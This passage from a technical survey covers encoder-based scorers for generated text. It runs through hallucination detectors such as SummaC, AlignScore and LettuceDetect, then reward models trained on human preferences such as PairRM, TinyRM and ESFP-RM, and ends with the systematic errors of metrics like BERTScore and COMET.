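The maximum of each column is the strongest support that any article sentence gives to the corresponding summary sentence. The simple version of SummaC averages these maxima, which gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. The low third maximum also identifies the third summary sentence as the unsupported one.

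A maximum depends on a single pair, so one overconfident prediction can hide an error. The second version, SummaC-Conv, uses every value in the column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1, and a small learned layer turns these counts into a score for the sentence. Laban and colleagues trained this layer on 10,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples and left the entailment model unchanged.

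The table gives average balanced accuracy over six datasets of summaries that people had checked, and speed on one graphics processor.

| Scorer | Balanced accuracy (%) | Articles per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment on whole texts (MNLI) | 61.3 | 6,200 |
| FactCC | 62.8 | 13,900 |
| QuestEval, which generates and answers questions | 69.4 | 23 |
| SummaC, average of maxima | 72.1 | 435 |
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4 | 433 |

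Laban and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the training data mattered as much as the use of sentence pairs, which they call crucial. With a model trained only on MNLI, splitting both the source and the summary into sentences raised the simple version's accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, accuracy was 72.1% whether both texts were split or neither was. Splitting only the summary raised it slightly, to 73.1%. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022) likewise found that a longer premise sometimes works better than finely split text.

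### AlignScore: more training tasks and larger chunks

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the encoder more context and more varied training. It is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks: entailment, fact verification, paraphrase, sentence similarity, question answering, information retrieval and summarisation. Each example is converted to a context, a claim and a label for whether they agree. To score a long text, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and compares every generated sentence with every chunk. It then takes the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores, as in the simple version of SummaC.

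Much of that training data was unnecessary. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, removed poor examples and trained a RoBERTa model on about a tenth as many examples. AUROC, the probability that a random faithful text scores higher than a random unfaithful one, rose from 83.2% to 84.1%. Switching to a DeBERTa model already trained on entailment, and adding examples with altered names and numbers, raised it to 86.4%.

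They added the altered examples because AlignScore made some basic mistakes. It gave a score of 0.97 to a sentence that misspelled "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze". A correct sentence about the height of a mountain range scored 0.98 when it used "2,000 ft", as the source did, but 0.02 when it used "2000 ft". *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) also found that specialised metrics do worse on hard examples than on easy ones.

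### From averages to single claims

Averaging sentence scores can hide a serious error in a long text. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89. Taking the minimum would expose the error, but a single mistake by the encoder would then be enough to give a faithful text a low score.

HallDetect, from *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), first uses a small generative model to split the output into single claims. It then splits the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, and the larger DeBERTaV3 compares each claim with each of the 31 chunks. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability, which may come from different chunks. If any claim scores 0 or less, HallDetect flags the whole output. Otherwise, it scores the output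 with the geometric mean of the claim scores, which is closer to the lowest score than an ordinary average would be. For claims scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.33 and the ordinary average is 0.58.

The same DeBERTaV3 caught 52% of unfaithful news summaries when it read whole texts, and HallDetect caught at least 96%. But between 36% and 42% of the news summaries that HallDetect flagged were faithful, compared with 17% for the whole-text method. Among the dialogue summaries it flagged, nearly four in five were faithful. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't test claim splitting and chunking separately, so either could account for the gain.

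### LettuceDetect: marking unsupported words

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages relevant to a question and a generator answers from them. The answer may be right except for a word or two, so it helps to know which words lack support. RAGTruth is a dataset of 18,000 generated texts in which people marked the unsupported words. The texts are answers to questions, business reviews written from structured data, and news summaries. In one example, a passage says that the third quartile splits off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data. The generator wrote "highest 75%", and the annotators marked those two words.

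Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, fine-tuned ModernBERT to predict such labels. The input is the passages, the question and the answer, up to 4,096 tokens in total. As in xCOMET, the encoder labels each token in place. It predicts the probability that each answer token is unsupported, and neighbouring tokens above 0.5 form a span. The training loss includes only answer tokens. The median RAGTruth example has 741 tokens, so most would exceed BERT's 512-token limit.

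The table gives F1 on RAGTruth, first for deciding whether a text contains any hallucination and then for the overlap between predicted and marked spans.

| Detector | Kind | Whole texts: F1 (%) | Spans: F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-HAT | fine-tuned generative model, 8 billion parameters | 83.9 | – |
| LettuceDetect, larger | encoder, 0.4 billion | 79.2 | 58.9 |
| Llama-2 | fine-tuned generative model, 13 billion | 78.7 | 52.7 |
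| LettuceDetect, smaller | encoder, 0.15 billion | 76.1 | 55.4 |
| Luna | encoder (DeBERTa) | 65.4 | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | LLM judge | 63.4 | 28.3 |

GPT-4-turbo caught 98% of the texts with hallucinations, but more than half of the texts it flagged had none. LettuceDetect raised fewer false alarms and processed 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU. It was much weaker on summaries, where it found only 35% of the text marked as hallucinated.

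### Encoders and generative detectors in 2026

In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) extended the task to program code and the output of developer tools. They trained mmBERT, a multilingual encoder related to ModernBERT, and Qwen3.5, a generative model, on the same data. They also prompted gpt-oss-120b, a much larger generative model, without training it. The table gives F1 for spans.

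| Material | mmBERT, 0.3 billion | Qwen3.5, 2 billion | gpt-oss, 120 billion, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Tool output | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Research papers | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Software documentation | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The encoder beat the prompted judge on everything except research papers, but the test favours trained detectors. A language model had inserted the errors into correct answers, and both trained models had been trained on many errors made the same way. Qwen3.5 could also accept four times as much text as mmBERT, which matters for code. Training on similar material helps, since the original LettuceDetect scored only 0.17 on code. On RAGTruth, where people marked real errors, mmBERT scored 0.53 and Qwen3.5 scored 0.57, both slightly below the 0.59 that Kovács and Recski had reported for the original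 LettuceDetect.

Other comparisons on RAGTruth depend heavily on how researchers train the encoder. In *SIRIN* (2026), the larger ModernBERT had an F1 of 49% for detecting hallucinated answers to questions, behind GPT-5.4-mini without fine-tuning (60%) and a fine-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters (71%). LettuceDetect reported 70% with the same encoder. *SIRIN*'s encoder may have scored lower because it was adapted with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. On summaries, the fine-tuned Qwen3 scored 72% and LettuceDetect 60%, so the generative model does have an advantage there.

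Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, used ModernBERT to find the relevant part of the source as well. Their method masks each word of the output and looks for a source token whose vector matches the one at the mask. If no match is good enough, it flags the word. In a hand-checked sample, it misjudged 12 of 71 invented words but 32 of 41 words that contradicted the source, probably because a wrong number or name still resembles the right one in the source, as "sunny" resembles "cold" in BERTScore.

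Much larger models now lead the main public ranking for this task, LLM-AggreFact, which covers 11 datasets. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the six models with the highest averages, between 77.8% and 79.5% balanced accuracy. Like encoders, these models output probabilities instead of text, but the four with published sizes have 9 or 27 billion parameters. Even these six reach only 64–68% on multi-sentence news summaries. The paper's own system scored 76% on those summaries by splitting claims into parts and using three models. Most of that gain probably came from the strongest of the three, which, judging by the paper's figures, scored only about two points below the full system on a sample of the same summaries.

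### Claims that need several sentences or arithmetic

Comparing sentence pairs fails when the evidence for a claim is spread across several sentences. For example, a source might say "The firm had 400 employees in January" and later "It dismissed 150 of them in March". Neither sentence alone entails "The firm dismissed more than a third of its staff", so every value in that claim's column of SummaC's matrix should be low. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) still scores each retrieved sentence separately, so it has the same limitation.

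An entailment model can fail to recognize a supported claim when the source sentence contains a pronoun. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "However, it was not implemented until 1998", where "it" is the programming language Plankalkül, named one sentence earlier. Given only that sentence, a RoBERTa entailment model labelled the claim that Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998 as neutral. Adding the earlier text often pushed the input past the model's 512-token limit, and the model still performed poorly on claims that combined several parts of the text.

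Larger chunks give the encoder more of the evidence, but the encoder must also learn to combine it. MiniCheck (Tang et al., 2024) is trained for this on examples written by GPT-4 that require several facts from several sentences. It was released in RoBERTa, DeBERTa and encoder-decoder versions. The encoder-decoder version is still in use, but its accuracy varies by task. In *MuninAI* (2026), its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.95 for answers to questions and 0.71 and 0.72 for the other two tasks.

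Arithmetic is harder still to check, because a correct total may appear nowhere in the source, and FactCC's number swaps train an encoder to mark numbers that don't match as unsupported. None of these studies measures arithmetic separately, but AlignScore's trouble with a comma in "2,000" suggests that it may also handle arithmetic poorly. Hobbs and Hinson use a separate rule to compare the numbers in a claim with those in its source. For sums and percentages, a program that does the calculation is a safer check than an entailment score.

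### Support is not truth, relevance or completeness

An entailment score measures only whether the source supports the summary. If the source is wrong, a faithful summary repeats the error and still scores well. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the source should score badly, and Laban and colleagues call such a summary accurate but inconsistent.

Some faithfulness metrics penalise only contradictions, so an answer can score high without support from a source. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used an LLM-based metric of this kind. Answers written without retrieved passages scored 0.98, higher than answers written with them (about 0.90), because there was nothing to contradict. A metric that requires entailment would reject nearly every claim in the answers written without passages.

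Neither kind of metric checks whether the output answers the question or covers the main points. In the SummaC example, deleting the unsupported third sentence raises the summary's score from 0.67 to 0.985, and deleting the second sentence as well would barely change it. A passage copied word for word from the source also scores close to 1, even if it has nothing to do with the question, because every sentence entails itself.

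## How is an encoder trained as a reward model on human preferences?

An entailment score doesn't measure whether a reply is useful, and most requests to a chatbot come without a reference answer or a source. People find it easier to choose the better of two replies to the same prompt than to rate each reply from 0 to 100, and raters differ in how they use such scales. A reward model learns to score replies by training on many thousands of these choices.

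Human preference choices are noisy. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gives an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 choices. A user asks for pranks to play on a nerd at school. The chosen reply suggests tricking someone gullible out of a wallet or phone, and the rejected reply suggests filling a locker with dog poop. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling for HH-RLHF and similar collections at 60–70%, because annotators disagree with each other.

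### The Bradley-Terry loss

The encoder reads the prompt and one reply together, and a linear layer outputs a score *r*. The training data has no target values for *r*, only a record of which reply won. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects the two. It gives each reply a strength of exp(*r*) and assumes that replies win in proportion to their strengths. If the chosen reply scores *r*⁺ and the rejected one *r*⁻, the probability of the observed choice is

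P = exp(*r*⁺) / (exp(*r*⁺) + exp(*r*⁻)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻))) = σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻),

where σ is the sigmoid function. Training looks for the weights that make all the observed choices together as probable as possible. Maximising a product of probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logs, so the loss for one pair is

−log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻).

| Chosen reply's score | Rejected reply's score | Probability of the choice | Loss |
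|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The slope of the loss with respect to *r*⁺ is −(1 − P), and with respect to *r*⁻ it is 1 − P. Each training step therefore raises *r*⁺ and lowers *r*⁻ in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.27 when *r*⁺ is 1.2 and *r*⁻ is 0.2, and 0.73 if the scores are swapped. Pairs that the encoder already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect.

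Disagreement between people limits how far apart training pushes the scores. If 73% of people choose one reply and 27% the other, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The gap reflects how often people would choose the higher-scoring reply, which isn't the same as how much better it is.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and 0 isn't the border between good and bad replies. Scores for different prompts also needn't be comparable.

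### OpenAssistant's DeBERTa

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, released a well-known encoder of this kind, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023). It is the large version of DeBERTaV3 with a single output, the score. To compare two answers, a user scores each one together with the question and subtracts one score from the other. In one of the project's examples, someone just out of jail asks for advice about the future, and a friendly reply scores higher than an insult.

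OpenAssistant trained the model on four collections and tested it on held-out pairs from each. The model's choice matched the label for 69.3% of pairs from HH-RLHF, 71.5% of pairs of summaries and 61.6% of pairs of answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web. It reached 99.9% on the fourth collection, which contains synthetic answers, but this result is not very informative because OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern reveals the better answer. Another version with the same encoder reached only 55.6% on HH-RLHF, so the details of training can matter as much as the choice of encoder.

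Encoders can still compete with decoders on the HH-RLHF dataset. Oprea and Bâra fine-tuned ten models on it, and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 72%. Two decoders with about 7 billion parameters, Starling-RM and OpenAssistant's Pythia model, got 70% and 69%. The DeBERTa had an advantage because it had already been trained on HH-RLHF.

Oprea and Bâra then gave the scoring layer four extra inputs: the reply's length, a toxicity score, a refusal flag, and the reply's similarity to the prompt. DeBERTa's accuracy rose to 83%, and toxicity was the most useful single addition. This result needs replication because it is far above the ceiling Lambert and colleagues give for the dataset.

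Accuracy is lower on unfamiliar data. According to the model card of another encoder, *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, OpenAssistant's model agreed with 60.1% of 1,987 choices from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. The newer encoder has fewer than half as many parameters and reached 70.3%, but it had trained on UltraFeedback. Its higher score doesn't make it the better reward model, according to the card. On a set of just 15 human choices from elsewhere, the newer encoder got 6 right.

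### PairRM: reading both replies together

A Bradley-Terry encoder scores each reply separately, without comparing it directly to another. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, argue that this misses subtle differences between replies from good generators. Their ranker is a cross-encoder that reads the prompt and both replies together.

1. Join the prompt, reply A and reply B into one input, with a special marker before each.
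2. Run the encoder and keep the vectors at the three markers.
3. Feed the prompt's vector and A's vector to a small network, which outputs a score for A. Do the same for B.
4. Subtract B's score from A's to get the confidence that A is better.

A's tokens can attend to B's, so A's score depends on the reply beside it. The loss is binary cross-entropy, with a target of 1 for the better reply and 0 for the worse. (The formula in the paper leaves out the part that pushes the worse reply's score down. Without it, a model could minimise the loss by giving every reply a high score.)

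Jiang and colleagues tested a ranker that reads replies jointly, using replies from 11 generators. ChatGPT had ranked these replies by comparing them in pairs. The ranker's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's ranking, compared with 0.41 for a cross-encoder that read one reply at a time and 0.40 for a bi-encoder. The three models were also trained differently, so joint reading may not explain the whole gap.

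Pairwise comparisons still have to be combined into a ranking. In this made-up example, each number is the confidence that the row's reply is better than the column's when the row's reply comes first in the input.

| First reply | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| B | −1.1 | – | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |

Jiang and colleagues offer three ways to choose a winner. MaxLogits scores each reply as the sum of its row minus the sum of its column. A gets (1.5 − 0.2) − (−1.1 + 0.4) = 2.0, C gets 0.4 and B gets −2.4, so A ranks first. MaxWins counts the comparisons each reply wins, regardless of margin. C wins three of its four, A two and B one, so C ranks first.

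The way to pick the best reply with the fewest comparisons is to go through the list once, keeping the better reply each time. If the software starts with A, it keeps A over B and then replaces A with C. If it starts with C, it replaces C with B and then B with A. The outcome depends on the starting point because the verdicts form a cycle. Over both orders of each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Bradley-Terry scores can't produce a cycle, since a reply that outscores B also outscores everything below B.

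For ten replies, the full table takes 90 runs of the encoder. A single pass through the list takes 18, because each of its nine comparisons uses both orders. Scoring the replies separately takes 10. Jiang and colleagues found that the single pass reduces quality only slightly. When they used the ranker to choose among candidate news summaries, the chosen summaries had an average ROUGE score of 47.4 with MaxLogits and 47.3 with either of the other methods.

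The order of the replies matters because an encoder takes in each token's position. In the table, whichever of B and C comes first wins. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training, and the ranker then picked the same reply in either order more than 90% of the time. Running both orders and subtracting one result from the other removes a constant advantage for the first position. If B is better than C by *d* and coming first adds *b*, the two results are *d* + *b* and −*d* + *b*, and their difference is 2*d*.

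This first ranker learned from automatic metrics, mainly BARTScore, which uses an encoder-decoder. People usually use the name for LLM-Blender's *PairRM* (2023), which has the same encoder, DeBERTaV3-large, but learned from six preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Researchers have also used PairRM to label training data for generators.

PairRM agreed with human choices between chatbot replies 59.0% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 63.9%, and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, reached 56.0%. Random guessing gets 34%. LLM-Blender attributes PairRM's performance to both the joint reading and the training data but doesn't separate their effects. PairRM accepts only 412 tokens per reply, or about 300 English words, so it can't judge the end of a long answer.

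### TinyRM: preference as a missing word

PairRM adds a new scoring network to the encoder. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) instead reuses the part of ModernBERT that fills in masked words. The input starts with an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", followed by the problem and the two replies, labelled Choice 0 and Choice 1. It ends with "The better option is choice" and a mask symbol. Training uses cross-entropy loss on the digit that fills the mask.

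This is called a cloze format, after the school exercise of filling in blanks. Comparing only the two digits gives Choice 0 a probability of σ(*z*₀ − *z*₁), where *z*₀ and *z*₁ are the encoder's raw scores for the digits. The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but each raw score depends on both replies, so it can't be reused as one reply's score in another comparison.

Pan tried two other formats, and both did worse. One used the usual classification layer on a pooled vector. The other labelled every token according to whether its reply was chosen or rejected, in the hope that more labels would teach the encoder more. This probably gives many tokens a misleading label, because a rejected reply may be correct until its last line.

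Pan doesn't give the scores for either format, so the size of the cloze format's advantage is unknown. The cloze format may do better because its word-filling layer is already trained, whereas a classification layer starts from random weights. But BERTJudge does well with an ordinary classification layer, so the advantage may not extend to other tasks.

TinyRM also freezes the encoder's lower layers, those nearest the input, during fine-tuning. This keeps them at their pretrained values to preserve general knowledge of language. An automated search chose how many layers to freeze. For the larger ModernBERT, which has 28 layers, it chose 26 for chat, 12 for reasoning and 7 for safety. For the smaller one, which has 22, it chose 2 for chat, 17 for reasoning and 12 for safety. The two chat settings are near opposites, so these results don't suggest a general rule for how many layers to freeze.

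The reasoning models also used weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation (DoRA). It builds on LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it. DoRA separates the length of each column of *W* from its direction:

*W*′ = *m* · (*W* + *BA*) / ‖*W* + *BA*‖.

Here ‖·‖ is the length of each column, and *m* is a list of new lengths. Training adjusts *m*, *B* and *A*. Pan used a rank of 128, so *B* has 128 columns and *A* has 128 rows. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, that gives 263,168 trainable numbers, about a quarter of the matrix's 1,048,576. Pan reports that DoRA clearly beat full fine-tuning on reasoning, but again gives no figures.

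Pan trained each specialist model for one pass over public preference data from its own domain. The chat model was trained on about 183,000 pairs, mostly from HH-RLHF, while the reasoning model was trained on 55,000 and the safety model on 42,000. Pan also trained a single model on the combined data.

### What the RewardBench scores show

Pan used RewardBench, a test that Lambert and colleagues built from prompts that each have one chosen and one rejected reply. A reward model gets a point when it scores the chosen reply higher, so guessing gives 50%. Pan combined the two chat sections, one of which contains trick questions, and averaged the result with the reasoning and safety scores.

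| Model | Parameters (billions) | Chat (%) | Reasoning (%) | Safety (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM (decoder) | 70 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| TinyRM, three larger specialists | 0.4 each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (LLM judge) | – | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, three smaller specialists | 0.15 each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for all domains | 0.4 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
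| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | 0.4 | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |

The 86.4% score comes from three encoders, each tested only on the domain it was trained for, while the 70-billion-parameter model had to handle every domain. For a general reward model, the fair comparison is the all-domain encoder's 75.6% against the 70-billion-parameter model's 91.0%, a gap of 15 points instead of 5. Even the smaller specialists beat the larger all-domain encoder. Pan tried to merge the specialists by averaging their weights, but the merged model didn't do well across all domains. Specialists are still useful when the type of text to be scored, such as code or a refusal, is known in advance.

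TinyRM also had an easier task because it reads both replies at once, whereas Lambert and colleagues have reward models score each reply separately. Much of the reasoning section pairs a correct program with a buggy version, and an encoder that reads both can look for the line where they differ. Pan acknowledges that the comparison isn't equal but argues that real applications could use the same set-up. They could when choosing between candidates, but not when scoring a single reply. Pan doesn't report how often TinyRM's choice changes when the order of the replies is reversed.

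Pan's way of combining the scores also raises the specialists' overall score. The official method would lower it by about one or two points, because it gives each chat section the same weight as reasoning or safety, and chat is TinyRM's weakest domain. Pan doesn't mention a separate validation set for the automated search. If the search picked settings by their RewardBench scores, the reported results are somewhat too high.

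The advantage over OpenAssistant's DeBERTa comes mostly from reasoning, where the older model scored 38.5%, well below chance. Style may explain this, because each mathematics pair contains a correct solution written by a human and an incorrect one written by a language model. An encoder that favours the way language models write would tend to choose the incorrect solutions, while one that favours human writing could score well without checking any mathematics.

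TinyRM differs from the older model in its pretraining, preference data, input format and fine-tuning method, and Pan left testing the techniques one at a time to future work. The preference data may well explain the gap, since the older model's data wasn't aimed at code or mathematics. On chat, the older model beat TinyRM by four points. Pan raised TinyRM's chat score to 83.9% by first training it on ordinary conversations from OpenAssistant, which suggests that its earlier training included too little dialogue.

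### ESFP-RM: an encoder with written explanations

Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries*, also use a cloze format, but their method scores one reply at a time with help from a generator. They presented the method, ESFP-RM, at AAAI 2026. It works in three steps.

1. OPT, a generative model from Meta, writes two short explanations, one arguing that the reply is good and one arguing that it is bad.
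2. BERT or DeBERTa reads the prompt, the reply, one of the explanations and a question about whether the answer is correct, with a mask where "Yes" or "No" belongs. It does this once for each explanation.
3. The reward is the higher of the two probabilities of "Yes".

If the probability of "Yes" is 0.81 with the favourable explanation and 0.35 with the critical one, the reward is 0.81. Fine-tuning trains the encoder to predict the correct label with either explanation, so that its prediction doesn't simply follow whichever explanation it is given. ESFP-RM relies heavily on the generator, so it is not an encoder-only scorer and loses some of an encoder's speed.

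The table shows accuracy on two collections that the models hadn't trained on. RMB is a benchmark for reward models, and SHP contains preferences from Reddit.

| Reward model | RMB, helpful (%) | RMB, harmless (%) | SHP (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESFP-RM with DeBERTa | 61.4 | 69.1 | 52.8 | 61.1 |
| ESFP-RM with BERT | 59.1 | 68.1 | 53.9 | 60.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 55.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 | 58.7 |
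| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) as judge, with explanations | 54.2 | 68.3 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| DeBERTa without explanations | 52.6 | 60.1 | 50.9 | 54.5 |

Explanations added 6.6 points to DeBERTa's average, and ESFP-RM beat decoders many times its size. None of the models did well, though, and all were close to chance on SHP. Ning and colleagues also tried versions of OPT from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Better explanations helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

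They also used the scores to train Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o compared its replies with those of a generator trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Excluding ties, the version trained with ESFP-RM and DeBERTa won 61% of comparisons on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness. On summaries it won 70%, while a version trained with Llama 3.1 as the judge won 73%.

Ning and colleagues argue that masked models, once given explanations, understand text better than generators. Their main evidence is that, on the entailment dataset e-SNLI, explanations raised DeBERTa's score from 59.8% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5's from 65.7% to 78.1%. But e-SNLI comes with explanations that people wrote for the correct label, such as "a grin suggests happiness". If the test used those, they revealed much of the answer, and the result may show only that DeBERTa is good at using such hints.

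### Encoders on newer benchmarks

The original RewardBench became too easy for the best reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. In most sections, the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* than on the original.

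Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models. None of the 21 leading models they list is encoder-only, and the smallest has 3 billion parameters, several times as many as PairRM or TinyRM. The top model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 84.1%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, likewise describes the usual reward model as a left-to-right language model with a linear layer on the last token. Encoders may be missing partly because few people now train them for this purpose.

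The new format would also be awkward for TinyRM, which compares only two replies at a time and would need 12 runs to compare every pair among four replies in both orders. The Ties section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the right answers. A Bradley-Terry encoder can be tested this way directly, whereas TinyRM would first need a rule like MaxLogits to turn its pairwise choices into scores.

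Malik and colleagues also found that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results in reinforcement learning. Performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the generator came from different model families. An encoder never comes from the same family as the generator it trains, so it may work less well in training than expected from its accuracy on preference pairs.

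## What errors do encoder scores make on ordinary text?

A scorer that agrees well with human ratings on average can still make consistent mistakes. Fine-tuning makes the scorer rely more on any pattern that goes with high ratings in the training data, including ones unrelated to quality, such as a text's length or language. Gehrmann lists these spurious correlations among the problems that metrics and reward models share. An ordinary test set contains too few examples of each mistake to reveal it, so researchers build tests for one kind of error at a time.

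### Small edits that change the meaning

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) stress-tested metrics in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They took texts with at least two human versions, scored one against the others, then damaged it and scored it again. A metric failed if its average score didn't fall as the damage increased. Their 18 tests of fluency and consistency included one that negated random sentences. Most metrics passed most tests, and negation isn't among the failures they list.

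The test is easy to pass because any drop in the score counts. Suppose each of a candidate's 20 tokens has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its counterpart in the reference, and someone inserts "not" into the candidate, where its best match is 0.60. If the other vectors stay the same, BERTScore's precision drops from 0.95 to 0.933 and its F1 from 0.95 to 0.942. An accurate paraphrase could easily lower F1 by more than this 0.008.

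Challenge sets test whether a metric scores a good translation above an incorrect one on each example, instead of relying on an average. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) covers 68 kinds of translation error, from changed characters to mistakes that take world knowledge to catch. After testing the metrics from the 2022 WMT competition, Amrhein and colleagues recommended giving more weight to the source and less to word overlap with the reference, which barely changes when a translation gets one name or number wrong.

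Removing the reference doesn't seem to solve the problem, given how poorly CometKiwi did in 2025. Amrhein and colleagues also suggest combining metrics with different strengths. Training on altered sentences or adding a rule that compares numbers can help with particular edits.

In 2026 tests, BERTScore still gave high scores to related but wrong answers. Most of the evidence on how COMET and similar metrics handle negation, swapped roles, names and numbers is older. *ACES* (2023) repeated the test on the following year's metrics, but those also predate the current ones.

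### Cut-off, repetitive and reordered text

Many metrics failed a test in which He and colleagues cut words off the end of the output. On news summaries, BERTScore's precision rose as they cut more, which cancelled the fall in recall, so F1 didn't drop. They suspect this is because different summaries of an article resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end. All the metrics passed the test on short translations, where candidate and reference were nearly identical and missing words were easier to detect. He and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall as well as F1, or giving recall more weight.

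An early reference-free version of COMET also failed this test and another in which the output was a copy of the source.

Repetition can raise an encoder's fluency score. One metric masks each word in turn and measures how well RoBERTa predicts it. Real Wikipedia passages scored −2.99 (higher is better), while random sequences of the ten most common four-word phrases scored −1.14, probably because RoBERTa can predict a masked word from the rest of a common phrase. He et al. suggest adding a separate measure of repeated phrases.

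MAUVE, a metric that compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, detected errors early in a text better with the encoder RoBERTa than with the decoder GPT-2. It represents each text by the model's vector for the final token. He et al. replaced ten tokens in passages of about 256 tokens. Replacing tokens at the start lowered MAUVE by 96% with RoBERTa but only 1% with GPT-2, while replacing them at the end lowered it by at least 96% with either model. GPT-2's final token can attend to the whole text, but it attends mostly to nearby tokens.

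Swapping sentences didn't reliably lower MAUVE scores computed with RoBERTa, but it did with ELECTRA. Like DeBERTaV3, ELECTRA was pretrained to detect replaced tokens. He et al. think this makes it more sensitive to errors, though they didn't test DeBERTaV3.

### Empty and wrong-language outputs

A scorer is trained mostly on real attempts at the task, so its scores for anything else can be arbitrary. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) used COMET-22 to score several kinds of output that no user would accept. The table shows the average scores.

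| Output | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested |
|---|---|---|
| Translation in the requested language | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Translation in the other of the two languages | 0.797 | 0.807 |
| Translation in Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| Unrelated sentence in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 |
| Empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 |

Writing Russian instead of Ukrainian lowered the score by only 0.025. A multilingual encoder tends to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in related languages, which helps it compare a source with a translation but makes a wrong language hard to detect. This is harder still for CometKiwi because its input doesn't specify the requested language. CometKiwi also gave an empty line a higher score than the real translation for 8 of 550 German sentences translated into English.

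Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identifier and setting the score of empty and wrong-language outputs to 0. They also suggest checking with BLEU or chrF, because these metrics score text near 0 when it shares nothing with the reference.

In the 2025 WMT competition, some systems wrote Serbian in Latin script instead of Cyrillic, and others mixed languages when asked for Bhojpuri. Lavie and colleagues tested how well the scorers and second human raters could identify, in these systems' output, translations that the first rater had scored below 10. The table gives F1 at each scorer's best threshold.

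| Scorer | Serbian (%) | Bhojpuri (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 86 | 78 |
| Claude 4 (LLM judge) | 73 | 61 |
| CometKiwi | 55 | 58 |
| BERTScore | 50 | 51 |
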